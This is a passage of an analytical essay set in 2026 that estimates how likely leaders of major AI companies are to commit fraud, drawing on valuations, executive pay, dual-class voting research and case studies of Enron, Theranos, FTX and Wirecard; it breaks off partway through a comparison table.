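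OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025 and $852 billion in March 2026. In November it raised money at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, a report on that fundraising, puts OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at about $10 billion, up about 50% from the previous quarter, and its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion.

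In September investors offered to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). The company later lowered its fundraising target from $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, because investors were less interested than it had expected. It also delayed its planned stock market listing to the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

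These events matter because of where the AI companies may be on the curve that Wang and colleagues found. When investors would fund almost any AI company, leaders had little need to lie. As investors' extreme optimism cools to ordinary optimism, a company that still needs a lot of money has more to gain from a flattering report. OpenAI, with large losses and a listing ahead, seems closer to that position than Anthropic, which has just raised $81 billion from the public. This is a judgment about temptation, not evidence that either company has misreported anything.

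The other companies face different pressures. Elon Musk's xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose share price also depends on rockets and satellites. SpaceX listed in June 2026 at $1.77 trillion and was worth about $1.95 trillion in November. Alphabet and Meta can pay for much of their AI work from advertising profits. DeepSeek was reportedly close to raising $12 billion in October, but little is public about its accounts.

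### Real growth and rising targets

Managers have less need to fake growth when their company is really growing. Anthropic's valuation rose nearly tenfold between September 2025 and November 2026, but its revenue rose twelvefold, so its valuation fell from about 33 times annualized quarterly revenue to about 26 times. The figure for OpenAI is about 31. On this measure, Anthropic's managers have lower expectations to meet than they did in September 2025, even though the company is worth far more. By contrast, the real profit of the software company in the example grew much more slowly than investors expected.

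But fast growth also leads investors to expect more of it, and no company can grow at such a rate for long. If investors eventually value a mature Anthropic at eight times yearly revenue, it would need about $219 billion a year to justify a price of $1.75 trillion. That is 3.2 times its third-quarter pace. At the third quarter's growth rate of 47%, it would get there in three quarters, but at 10% a quarter it would take about three years. Jensen's test for overvaluation was whether managers think they can justify the price, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether its managers do.

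Spending commitments raise the target further. Anthropic has agreed to buy nearly $900 billion of computing power, and its growth was already much slower in the third quarter than in the second, according to Cybernews' *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom*. Those commitments are about 11 times its annualized revenue of $81 billion at the end of October. If growth slows, a company with fixed commitments cannot cut spending as easily as one with flexible costs, so it may have to raise more money when its results are getting worse.

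The slowdown has already led some critics to accuse Anthropic of deliberately hiding its third-quarter results by leaving them out of the prospectus it published in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, rejected the claim because the company could not have prepared full statements to the required standard in 26 days. He expected the results to appear in the next version. The omission is very weak evidence of deception, because the third-quarter revenue was public before trading began (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026).

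Anthropic also told investors, "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Jensen advised managers to talk down a share price that had risen too high, and this warning does so slightly. But such warnings are routine in a prospectus, and investors still bid the shares up. The pressure will probably be greatest when growth first falls short of what investors expect. Most technology companies' shares fall after listing, often after their first quarterly results, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic becomes one of world’s most valuable public companies*.

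### What the leaders own

Dario Amodei kept about 237 million shares after selling 3.4 million in Anthropic's listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the first day's closing price, these were worth about $23 billion, counting options and restricted stock at the full share price. A 1% change in the price is worth about $230 million to him, more than 300 times his $700,000 salary. Bergstresser and Philippon's measure would be close to its maximum of 100% for him, as it would for almost any founder who has kept a large stake.

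He also received 992,500 options in 2025 with an exercise price of $2.38, according to a second Financial Express article, *Anthropic IPO* (2026). By the end of the first trading day, these were about $94 million in the money, three times the average at the restating companies that Efendi and colleagues studied. But the same would be true of many early employees at any startup whose value had soared. Options this far in the money also behave almost like ordinary shares, so they give him little of the reward for volatility that Armstrong and colleagues linked to misreporting.

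Amodei sold only about 1.4% of his shares in the listing, so he would lose far more in a collapse than he has made by selling. He and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*. The pledge reduces his personal gain from a higher share price, though it would still leave him about $4.6 billion at the listing price. But someone who wants to give away billions may also want the shares to be worth more.

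Sam Altman, by contrast, owns no direct stake in OpenAI, earns about $76,000 a year and now regrets not taking equity, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told Vanity Fair that if the share price drops, "then it falls". Such a statement is easy to make, but he does lack the direct financial motive that the pay studies measured.

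Altman still has to raise money and keep his job, and his wealth comes largely from investments in other companies. He left the board of one of them, the fusion company Helion, in March because Helion was looking to work with OpenAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has a stake in OpenAI worth almost $30 billion and a share of Altman's family fund, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses $38 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). Studies of stock pay do not cover these outside interests, so Altman's lack of shares does not prove that he has no financial conflict.

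Musk and Mark Zuckerberg hold most of their wealth in companies they run, and Sundar Pichai receives most of his pay in stock. Any adjustment for stock pay would therefore apply to most American AI company leaders and do little to distinguish between them.

### The size of the adjustment

The research does not justify a large adjustment. Studies disagree on whether stock pay increases misreporting at all, and the study with the most careful matching found no increase. The startup data link hot funding markets to 19% to 27% more detected fraud, but the study of newly listed companies found that extreme optimism can reduce fraud.

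The base rate already includes part of the effect of growth pressure, high valuations and stock pay. The 10% estimate for large companies covers 1998 to 2005, which includes the dot-com boom, when many of those companies had high share prices, ambitious targets and executives with large option packages. Raising the rate by the full effect of these pressures would count part of it twice.

A reasonable adjustment for OpenAI and Anthropic is to multiply the yearly start rate by between 1 and 1.5. This range is a judgment, since no study estimates the multiplier directly. A middle value of 1.25 would raise the earlier ten-year risk of a fraud allegedly involving the chief executive from 17% to about 21% at the low end, and from 32% to about 39% at the high end. A multiplier closer to 1 seems right for Alphabet and Meta, because they depend less on new money from investors. It may also be right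 for OpenAI and Anthropic while their growth meets expectations, with a higher multiplier for the years after growth slows.

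## Adjusting for founder control and unequal voting rights

A founder who owns a large block of ordinary shares loses heavily if the share price collapses, which gives him a reason to be careful. But some founders control a company without owning much of it, through dual-class shares that give one class of shareholder more votes per share than another. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) found that about 35% of American companies that went public in 2025 had unequal voting rights, up from about 10% in 2000. Most of the recent ones are venture-backed technology companies run by a founder.

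### How votes separate from ownership

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder owns 130 of them, or 13%, and each of his shares carries ten votes. Outside investors own the other 870, which carry one vote each. The founder has 1,300 of the 2,170 votes, or 60%, so he decides every ordinary vote, including who sits on the board. If any shares he sells turn into one-vote shares, as they usually do, he can keep a majority with as few as 91 shares (9.1%).

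Now suppose he has the company spend $1 billion on a venture that is worth only $700 million. His 13% share of the $300 million loss is $39 million. If the venture also brings him $50 million in benefits that the other shareholders do not get, such as business for another company he owns, he gains $11 million overall while they lose $261 million. With ordinary shares, he would need just over half the company for the same control. He would then bear about $150 million of the loss and would have no reason to go ahead. Economists call gains like his $50 million "private benefits of control."

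Control also affects the temptation to falsify accounts in two opposite ways. The software chief executive who booked sales early came out ahead if the chance of exposure was below about 25%. Her possible losses included $40 million of fines, legal fees and lost pay. If her votes let her keep the job, saving her $15 million of that, the threshold would rise to about 31%. But she would also have less reason to book sales early in the first place, because no board could replace her for missing a forecast. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

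### Company value and private benefits

For *Extreme Governance* (2010), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick compiled a list of American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. On average, insiders had about 60% of the votes and were entitled to 40% of the profits. Companies were worth more where insiders owned a larger part of the company, and less where insiders had more of the votes. But companies that choose dual-class shares may differ from others in other ways. According to Adams and Ferreira, when Gompers and colleagues tried to allow for this, the link with votes almost disappeared, while the link with ownership mostly held. A founder's small stake may therefore be a greater danger than his many votes.

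Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) studied whether insiders at 503 dual-class companies used their power at other shareholders' expense. They divided insiders' share of the votes by their share of ownership. Where this ratio was higher, chief executives earned more, and outside shareholders valued each dollar of the company's cash less. Investors also reacted worse to the companies' acquisitions, and the companies were less likely to withdraw from deals that investors disliked. These results fit the example of the $1 billion venture, but they are correlations, and the ratio rises both when insiders gain votes and when they sell shares. Overpaying for an acquisition is also usually lawful, so private benefits should not all be counted as misconduct.

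The effect seems to change as a company ages. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024) matched 563 dual-class companies with similar single-class companies that went public at about the same time, and compared their Tobin's q, a company's market value relative to the value of its assets. At the end of the year they went public, the dual-class companies averaged 3.20 and the others 2.81. The dual-class companies kept some of this advantage for about six years, but from the seventh year they were valued lower than the similar companies. Only those whose founder-managers were younger than 49 had started with an advantage. The later discount was concentrated in companies where the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of ownership had widened, usually because insiders had sold shares.

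One explanation is that a young founder knows things about the business that investors don't, and this knowledge becomes less valuable with time. Another is that companies in great demand at listing can get both a high price and unequal votes, in which case the votes did not cause the early advantage.

Older evidence from Belgium is consistent with this. After the Belgian parliament abolished dual-class shares in 1934, share prices fell slightly at companies that had used dual-class shares from the start but rose at companies that had adopted them later, mostly after listing. Adams and Ferreira warn that such results look more certain than they are, because companies' share prices move together around the time a law passes.

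Meta listed in 2012 and is well past its seventh year as a public company, while SpaceX and Anthropic listed only in 2026. If the pattern holds for these companies, Mark Zuckerberg's control is a greater risk to Meta's shareholders now than when the company was young.

### Accounts, investigations and boards

There is little evidence on misconduct itself. To adjust the base rate, we most need a comparison of class actions or SEC enforcement at dual-class and single-class companies. Few studies of dual-class companies examine anything but their value, and none of those that Adams and Ferreira describe makes this comparison.

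The accounting studies in their survey are mostly favorable to dual-class companies. Palas and Solomon (2022) found that dual-class companies published higher-quality financial reports, judged partly by how well one year's profit predicted the next. Related research using restatements as a check reached the same conclusion. A 2023 study by Palas and colleagues found that reporting quality rose as the gap between votes and ownership widened. Dayani (2026) found that dual-class companies published more voluntary profit forecasts, particularly when the news was bad. Solomon, Palas and Baranes (2020), in *The Quality of Information Provided by Dual‐Class Firms*, saw no need for stricter disclosure rules for these companies.

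These measures of accounting quality are only loosely related to fraud. A manager who books next year's sales early should score badly, because doing so makes profits harder to predict, but one who invents smooth, steady profits would score well. The measures also miss frauds outside the accounts, such as the one at Sotheby's.

Research on founders is less favorable. According to *Patrolling the Securities Laws Towards the SEC’s Investigation of Founder CEO Firms*, the SEC takes a particular interest in companies whose chief executive is a founder, mainly because of traits such as power, overconfidence and risk-taking, and is more likely to send them letters questioning their filings. But an investigation is weaker evidence of misconduct than even a settlement. The study also found more investigations of companies with better-known founders, so part of the difference may come from attention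 rather than conduct. In addition, many founder chief executives do not control the votes at their companies.

Weak boards could give a controlling founder more opportunity for misconduct. Baran and Forst (2015) studied 189 dual-class companies and found that where the gap between votes and ownership was wider, boards were less independent and included more employees and family members. In a larger and more recent sample, Adams and Ferreira found little difference between the boards of dual-class and single-class companies at the time of listing.

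Averages for dual-class companies are also an unreliable way to judge powerful founders. Field and Lowry (2022) studied American companies that went public between 1988 and 2017. A founder ran or chaired only about a third of those with dual-class shares, and in nearly 60% the chief executive had less than a tenth of the votes. In about a fifth, a parent company held the extra votes. An average across such a mixed group could easily hide an effect of founder control, whether harmful or beneficial.

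### The case for insulation

Supporters of dual-class shares argue that investors are often impatient. Google told investors in 2004 that outside pressure often leads companies to give up long-term opportunities to meet quarterly expectations. That pressure can also lead managers to falsify accounts, so removing it could reduce fraud as well as encourage research. *Dual Class Shares and Firm Valuation* found that restrictions on dual-class shares in the 1980s reduced companies' research output, value and profitability in the long run. Investors valued the right to use such shares most at research-intensive and well-governed companies.

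Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, cites Alphabet's founders and Warren Buffett as people who used extra votes to fund investments that took a decade to pay off, but acknowledges many cases in which the same power protected failure. Chemmanur and Jiao (2012) model how both can happen. Protection from shareholders lets a talented founder choose a valuable project that looks bad at first, but also lets an untalented founder stop trying.

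Insulating directors from shareholders may even improve decisions about whom to dismiss. *Governance and CEO Turnover* (Fisman, Khurana and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes directors' freedom to ignore shareholders from their dependence on the chief executive for their seats, two kinds of protection that researchers often combine. If shareholders blame the chief executive for bad luck, such as a fall in the price of oil, directors who can ignore them may keep a good manager whom other boards would dismiss.

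Fisman and colleagues tested whether protection from takeovers mainly shelters bad managers, using dismissals of chief executives at large American companies from 1994 to 2007. They measured protection by counting the rules that make a company harder to take over. The chief executives dismissed by well-protected boards had performed better beforehand than those dismissed elsewhere, and the ones these boards kept also performed better. If protection mainly sheltered bad managers, these boards should have dismissed people only after terrible results. The findings suggest that the protected boards were judging skill more than luck.

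The result does not support letting a founder choose his own directors. The benefit was greatest where more directors were independent or the chief executive was new to the job, so it came from boards that were independent of both shareholders and the chief executive. A founder with most of the votes is protected from both shareholders and the board. Fisman and colleagues also accept earlier evidence that protecting managers harms companies on average.

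Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) found more reassuring evidence when they compared turnover at 79 venture-backed dual-class companies with turnover at similar single-class ones. In both groups, 7.0% to 7.6% of chief executives a year resigned or lost their jobs for reasons other than a sale of the company. Poor performance explained 66% of departures at dual-class companies and 59% at single-class ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The chief executive's voting power made no difference to turnover. But these departures include founders who agreed to go, and the study did not test whether a board could remove a founder who had committed misconduct and refused to leave.

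### Who can remove the AI company leaders

The main American companies had very different arrangements in late 2026.

| Company | AI company leader | Who can elect most of the directors | Who can dismiss the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | The directors, whom he can replace |
| Alphabet | Sundar Pichai | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together | The directors |
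| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | Musk | Holders of class B shares, mainly Musk |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The OpenAI Foundation | The directors |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The directors |

Zuckerberg's position is close to that of the founder with 130 shares. Meta's recent proxy statements show him with about 13% of the shares and 61% of the votes. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after resisting shareholders who had raised such issues for years. If Meta paid the full amount, a 13% owner would bear about $2.3 billion and the other shareholders $15.7 billion. The settlement does not establish that Zuckerberg broke the law. Of the five companies, Meta fits the older dual-class studies best, because many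 companies in those studies also had insiders with most of the votes and a minority of the shares.

Alphabet also has dual-class shares, but its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, does not control the vote. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes. The board can dismiss Pichai, and he would need the founders' support to survive a dispute with it. The general data on large public companies and on dismissals therefore suit him better than the research on founder control.

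Musk is entitled to about 42% of SpaceX's profits and has more than 80% of the votes, according to Adams and Ferreira. He would bear a much larger part of any loss than Zuckerberg, but he is even harder to remove. Before the listing, Wang and Binnie (2026) reported in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* that, according to the company's filing, only a vote of class B shareholders could remove him as chief executive or chair. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* puts his share of the class B votes at around 94%. At most companies with a controlling founder, the directors can dismiss the founder, even if the founder can then replace them. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told Wang and Binnie that the SpaceX provision was uncommon.

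SpaceX has also made it harder for shareholders to sue. Mint reports that Texas law lets the company block lawsuits by shareholders who together own less than 3% of its stock, a stake worth about $58 billion at November's valuation. Investors must also take disputes to private arbitration and can't join class actions. The data include many companies with a share structure like SpaceX's, but few with these limits on lawsuits. Because much of the evidence on fraud comes from class actions, a future researcher could mistake the absence of class actions against SpaceX for evidence that the company was honest.

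OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Under the structure it adopted in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can replace them at any time. Altman has no shares and so no shareholder votes, although he was one of the Foundation's directors when the structure took effect. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nubank CEO David Vélez and BNY CEO Robin Vince joined OpenAI's boards in July.

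Shareholders can't vote out the Foundation's directors, who choose their own successors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the nonprofit but don't run it. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted a confidential draft prospectus in June, so outsiders can't yet read what voting rights it will offer public investors. The board has the formal power to dismiss Altman, but a dismissal might not last, since he returned within days of the one in 2023.

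Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share that elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trust can also remove those directors, and it has no financial stake in the company. Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust, and the other trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve.

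The seven co-founders own a company that holds another special share, with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. A majority of the seven decides how to cast those votes. If they can't form a majority, the votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

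Amodei therefore lacks founder control as an individual. He has one vote in seven among the founders, and the four directors whom the trust elects could dismiss him by majority vote. But the founders are a close group. His sister Daniela is Anthropic's president, chairs the board, and sits on the committee that handles board nominations, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the board.

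The founders' votes also do not depend on how many shares they own. Financial Express reported that together they had about 1.7 billion shares at the end of September, including some options. That is about 13% of the shares outstanding at the listing, similar to Zuckerberg's stake in Meta. If they give away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, they will own less than 3% and still have 50.1% of the votes. They will then have much less to lose if the company fails.

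Anthropic told investors that its structure has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Classifying it simply as a founder-led dual-class company would group it with Meta, even though Anthropic's chief executive is much easier to remove than Meta's.

The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's is a partial comparison for Anthropic's trust, because it had an independent board to protect its social mission. In 2021 that board tried to end sales in territories that Israel controls. The parent company, Unilever, overrode it in 2022 by giving an Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell there, and later spun off its ice-cream business. Fried and Reiter, whose analysis Fortune (2026) describes, argue that the directors' actions had backfired entirely. Anthropic's trust is stronger because it elects most of the whole company's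 board, while Unilever's directors did not answer to Ben & Jerry's. But one dispute over sales territory can't show whether a trust's directors would discover and stop misconduct by a chief executive.

### Changing the estimate

Only the startup data directly link founder control to alleged fraud. Among newly listed companies, founder-controlled boards were associated with 42% more detected fraud. This correlation comes from companies much smaller than Meta or SpaceX, and the accounting studies suggest no increase and perhaps a decrease. For Zuckerberg and Musk, multiplying the yearly rate at which frauds start by between 1 and 1.4 seems reasonable, though a value below 1 is possible. A multiplier of 1.2 would raise the ten-year risk of a fraud allegedly involving the chief executive from 17% to about 20% at the low end, and from 32% to about 37% at the high end.

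The estimates for Pichai, Altman and Amodei need no increase for founder control, since none of them can outvote the other shareholders or choose most of the board alone. This judgment is less certain for Altman and Amodei, because researchers have no group of similar companies to study.

Founder control matters more for the count of forced departures. Boards remove about 0.5% of American chief executives a year for misconduct, but that rate is almost useless for judging Zuckerberg or Musk, who would probably keep their jobs even if their directors wanted to remove them.

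## Comparing Enron, Theranos, FTX and Wirecard

Enron, Theranos, FTX and Wirecard help explain something that rates and multipliers do not, which is how a fraud can last for years when directors, auditors and investors all have reasons to look for it. Investigators and courts examined each company after its collapse and published much of what they found. These cases also shape what people expect a dishonest chief executive to look like, which can mislead them when they judge an AI company leader.

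### Enron

Enron, which traded gas and electricity, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) examined its false accounts for Enron's board in *Report of Investigation*. Many of these accounts depended on deals with companies that Enron had helped set up for that purpose. Accounting rules let Enron treat such a company as separate, and leave its debts off Enron's balance sheet, if an independent owner controlled the company and put up at least 3% of its assets. Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, managed two partnerships that supplied this outside money.

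Enron bought protection against losses on its investments from companies whose main asset was Enron's own stock. If its shares in a startup fell in value from $100 million to $60 million, for example, Enron would record a $40 million gain on the protection to cancel the loss. A bank selling the same protection would have paid Enron the $40 million, but in this arrangement nobody outside Enron had taken on the risk. When Enron's share price fell along with its investments, the companies could not pay.

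Such deals produced more than 80% of Enron's reported pretax earnings in the second half of 2000. Over five quarters, they inflated earnings by almost $1 billion. Enron also had to correct its accounts for 1997 to 2000 because of other partnerships. This cut its reported net income for those years by $508 million, or 19%. Fastow made at least $30 million from the partnerships. In one deal, he put in $25,000, and his family foundation received $4.5 million about two months later.

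The board knew that Fastow was on both sides of these deals and approved the arrangement. Its members were well qualified to judge it. The chair of the audit committee was a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school, and another member was a chartered accountant. But they spent little time on the details. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), the full board normally met five times a year, usually for an hour or two, and directors could remember only two occasions in many years when anyone voted against a proposal.

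Most of Enron's directors were outsiders, but a majority of these outsiders had financial ties to the company that weakened their independence. These ties were in addition to their board pay, which was worth about $350,000 a year. Enron paid one of them $493,914 for consulting in 2000. Enron and its chairman, Kenneth Lay, had also given nearly $600,000 over five years to a cancer center that two of the directors had led.

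The directors told the subcommittee that managers and the auditor, Arthur Andersen, had hidden the truth from them, and this was partly true. In August 2001 an Enron executive, Sherron Watkins, wrote to Lay that she feared the company would "implode" in accounting scandals. The outside directors heard about her letter in October, as one from an anonymous employee, but did not see it until Enron was collapsing. They also did not know that Andersen, at Enron's request, had removed a senior partner from overseeing the company's accounts.

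Andersen had repeatedly told the audit committee that Enron's accounting was high-risk. At a meeting in February 1999, according to a lawyer for one of the Andersen partners present, the auditors described some practices as pushing the limits. The committee's chair did not remember hearing this. The subcommittee drew up its list of more than a dozen warning signs after the collapse, when it was easier to see which ones mattered. Andersen had also approved the accounts and told the directors it was comfortable with them. The directors relied on that approval when they should have asked why the same firm was warning them. Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting, so it had a lot to lose by refusing to approve the accounts.

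A Senate committee analyzed how the SEC, the federal energy regulator, credit rating agencies and Wall Street analysts had also failed to expose the wrongdoing at Enron in time, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*. As a federal regulator, Wendy Gramm had promoted an exemption that benefited Enron, and she joined its board months later, according to Time's *Enron's Board Games*. A *Fortune* article questioned Enron's accounts in March 2001, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported on Fastow's partnerships that October.

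Powers and colleagues found it harder to establish what the chief executives knew. They could not compel anyone to testify, and they found conflicting evidence about Jeffrey Skilling, who ran Enron for six months in 2001. In 2006 a jury convicted Skilling and Lay of fraud. Lay died before sentencing, so a judge vacated his conviction. Skilling served about 12 years in prison, and Fastow, who pleaded guilty, received a six-year sentence.

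### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos at 19 and claimed that its portable analyzer could run a full range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. The SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018) alleges that she and the company's president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, raised more than $700 million by exaggerating or lying about the technology and the business. *SEC Charges Theranos With Widespread Fraud* (Brennan, 2018) reports that the alleged lies appeared in investor presentations, product demonstrations and media articles. According to the SEC's complaint, the analyzer could run only about a dozen tests, and Theranos used other manufacturers' machines for most of the rest. Theranos also told investors to expect more than $100 million of revenue in 2014, but earned little more than $100,000.

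Holmes settled with the SEC without admitting or denying wrongdoing. She agreed to pay $500,000 and give up her voting control, according to The Guardian's *Theranos and its founder Elizabeth Holmes charged with 'massive fraud'* (2018). Quartz's *SEC accuses Theranos and CEO Holmes of massive fraud* adds that she could not serve as an officer or director of a public company for ten years.

At her criminal trial, Holmes admitted that she had added the logos of two drug companies to reports that Theranos had written, though she denied meaning to mislead anyone. In January 2022 the jury convicted her on four counts of defrauding investors. It acquitted her on four counts concerning patients and could not agree on three others. The judge sentenced her to 11 years and three months, which she began serving in May 2023. An appeals court upheld her convictions in February 2025, and by January 2026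 she had asked President Trump to shorten her sentence. A separate jury convicted Balwani on all 12 counts, and he received almost 13 years.

Theranos's board included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, but few of the directors knew much about blood testing. Holmes held almost all the votes, so they could not have removed her even if they had understood the problem. Investors including Rupert Murdoch and the Walton family, heirs to Walmart, put in large sums without seeing audited accounts.

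Employees in the laboratory knew much more than the directors. Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, a director's grandson, both raised concerns internally, then left. Lawyers for Theranos pursued both after they spoke to a reporter. Institutional Investor's *SEC Charges Theranos' Holmes and Balwani With Massive Fraud* credits *The Wall Street Journal* with exposing the company. Cheung also complained to the federal agency that oversees laboratories, which found serious faults and in 2016 banned Holmes for two years from running a laboratory. Theranos closed in 2018.

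Other employees stayed for years. To understand why, Janine Crivelli, Manuel Hess, Dean Shepherd and Joakim Wincent studied 15 years of the company's history for a paper in the *Journal of Management*, using court testimony, internal emails, private messages, interviews and press reports. According to the University of St. Gallen, Holmes influenced her staff in two ways. She controlled information, decisions and contact with outsiders, which affected what employees knew. She was also the main source of the company's sense of purpose, which affected how they interpreted what they knew.

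Theranos employees could see a test result that would have looked like a failure at an established laboratory as a temporary setback on the way to something that would save lives, and colleagues often encouraged this view. Theories of white-collar crime describe similar excuses among offenders. Many employees had given years to the company, so when problems appeared, some doubted their own judgment before they doubted Holmes. Crivelli and colleagues found that employees kept reassessing whether to support or oppose the fraud, and their views went back and forth. Intimidation could keep them quiet at first, but it also weakened the trust that had made them loyal. Directors and investors should therefore be able to speak to employees and check technical evidence without going through the founder.

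This account is plausible, but it comes from one company. Much of the testimony came from people who knew by then that Theranos was a fraud and had reasons to describe themselves as misled or reluctant. Loyalty to a mission presumably also keeps employees at many honest startups through setbacks that really are temporary.

### FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange where customers deposited money and digital tokens. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, told customers their deposits were safe while his trading firm, Alameda Research, was spending them. When ordinary customers traded with borrowed money and their collateral ran low, FTX automatically sold their holdings. FTX secretly exempted Alameda from this rule, so Alameda could keep withdrawing other customers' money after its balance fell below zero.

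The first detailed account came from John Ray, who took over as chief executive on November 11, 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. He had previously overseen what was left of Enron. Ray wrote in *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (2022) that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting. Supervisors approved payments by replying with emojis in an online chat, and Bankman-Fried encouraged employees to use messaging apps that deleted their messages. Alameda's records showed loans of $1 billion to Bankman-Fried and $543 million to his co-founder Nishad Singh, though Ray did not trust any accounts from that period.

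Two audit firms had approved the 2021 accounts of the exchange businesses. But Ray could find no audited accounts for Alameda, so the exchange audits gave little assurance about the company that was using the exchange's deposits. His declaration, signed six days after he took over, was one side's sworn statement, not a court's finding. He believed that many employees, including some senior executives, had not known about the missing money.

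FTX's outside investors had little reason to pay for a thorough investigation because each held such a small stake. Axios' *FTX's new chief takes aim at former CEO Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022) notes that some of the world's most sophisticated investors had recently valued the business at tens of billions of dollars. But about 600 investors shared a quarter of the main exchange company, and to Ray's knowledge, none except the co-founders owned more than 2% of any part of the group.

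LedgerX, an FTX company that traded derivatives under the supervision of a US regulator, did much better than the rest of the group. It appeared to be solvent, and its digital assets were outside the control of Bankman-Fried and his co-founder Gary Wang. LedgerX had the same owner as the other companies but stricter outside rules, which suggests that supervision mattered, though this is only one comparison.

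The fraud came out quickly. On November 2, 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them. Wang, Singh and Alameda's chief executive, Caroline Ellison, pleaded guilty and testified against Bankman-Fried. A jury convicted him on all seven counts in November 2023. The judge found that customers had lost $8 billion and sentenced him to 25 years. In November 2025, his lawyer argued before an appeals court that the trial judge had unfairly kept out evidence that FTX had enough assets to repay its customers.

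### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, joined the DAX index of the country's largest listed companies in 2018. It reported large profits from countries where it had no license and relied on partner companies to process card payments. Its commissions supposedly went into accounts that a trustee held for it in Asia. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that the €1.9 billion in these accounts, about a quarter of its assets, probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency three days later.

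Journalists at the *Financial Times* had questioned Wirecard's accounts since 2015. Their most damaging reports drew on documents from Pav Gill, a company lawyer in Singapore who had started an internal investigation and then lost his job. Wirecard denied the reports and sued the newspaper. BaFin, the German financial regulator, banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares for two months in 2019. It also filed a criminal complaint against two of the journalists, which prosecutors later dropped.

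Wirecard's supervisory board, which oversees management in a German company, had no audit committee until 2019. That October the board asked the accounting firm KPMG for a special audit. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not confirm whether the partners' revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed, partly because the partners and the trustee had not cooperated. KPMG found that a large part of the profits lacked reliable evidence, but it did not declare a fraud.

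Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, approved its accounts for about a decade. For several years it relied on confirmations from the trustee rather than getting them directly from the bank that supposedly held the money. A parliamentary inquiry criticized EY, BaFin and the supervisory board in its June 2021 report. Audit regulators later fined EY €500,000 and banned it from taking on new audits of major companies for two years.

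The courts have not settled what Markus Braun, Wirecard's chief executive, knew. Prosecutors accuse him of fraud, market manipulation and false accounting. He denies the charges and argues that colleagues, including the fugitive chief operating officer Jan Marsalek, diverted real revenue without his knowledge. His trial opened in Munich in December 2022 and was still under way three years later. In 2022 a civil court declared the company's 2017 and 2018 accounts void, but that ruling does not establish that Braun knew they were false.

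### Conditions the companies shared

The table lists conditions that people often blame for these frauds.

| Condition | Enron | Theranos | FTX | Wirecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader controls the votes | Absent | Present: Holmes had almost all the votes | Present: Bankman-Fried owned 53% to 90% of the main businesses | Absent: Braun owned about 7% |
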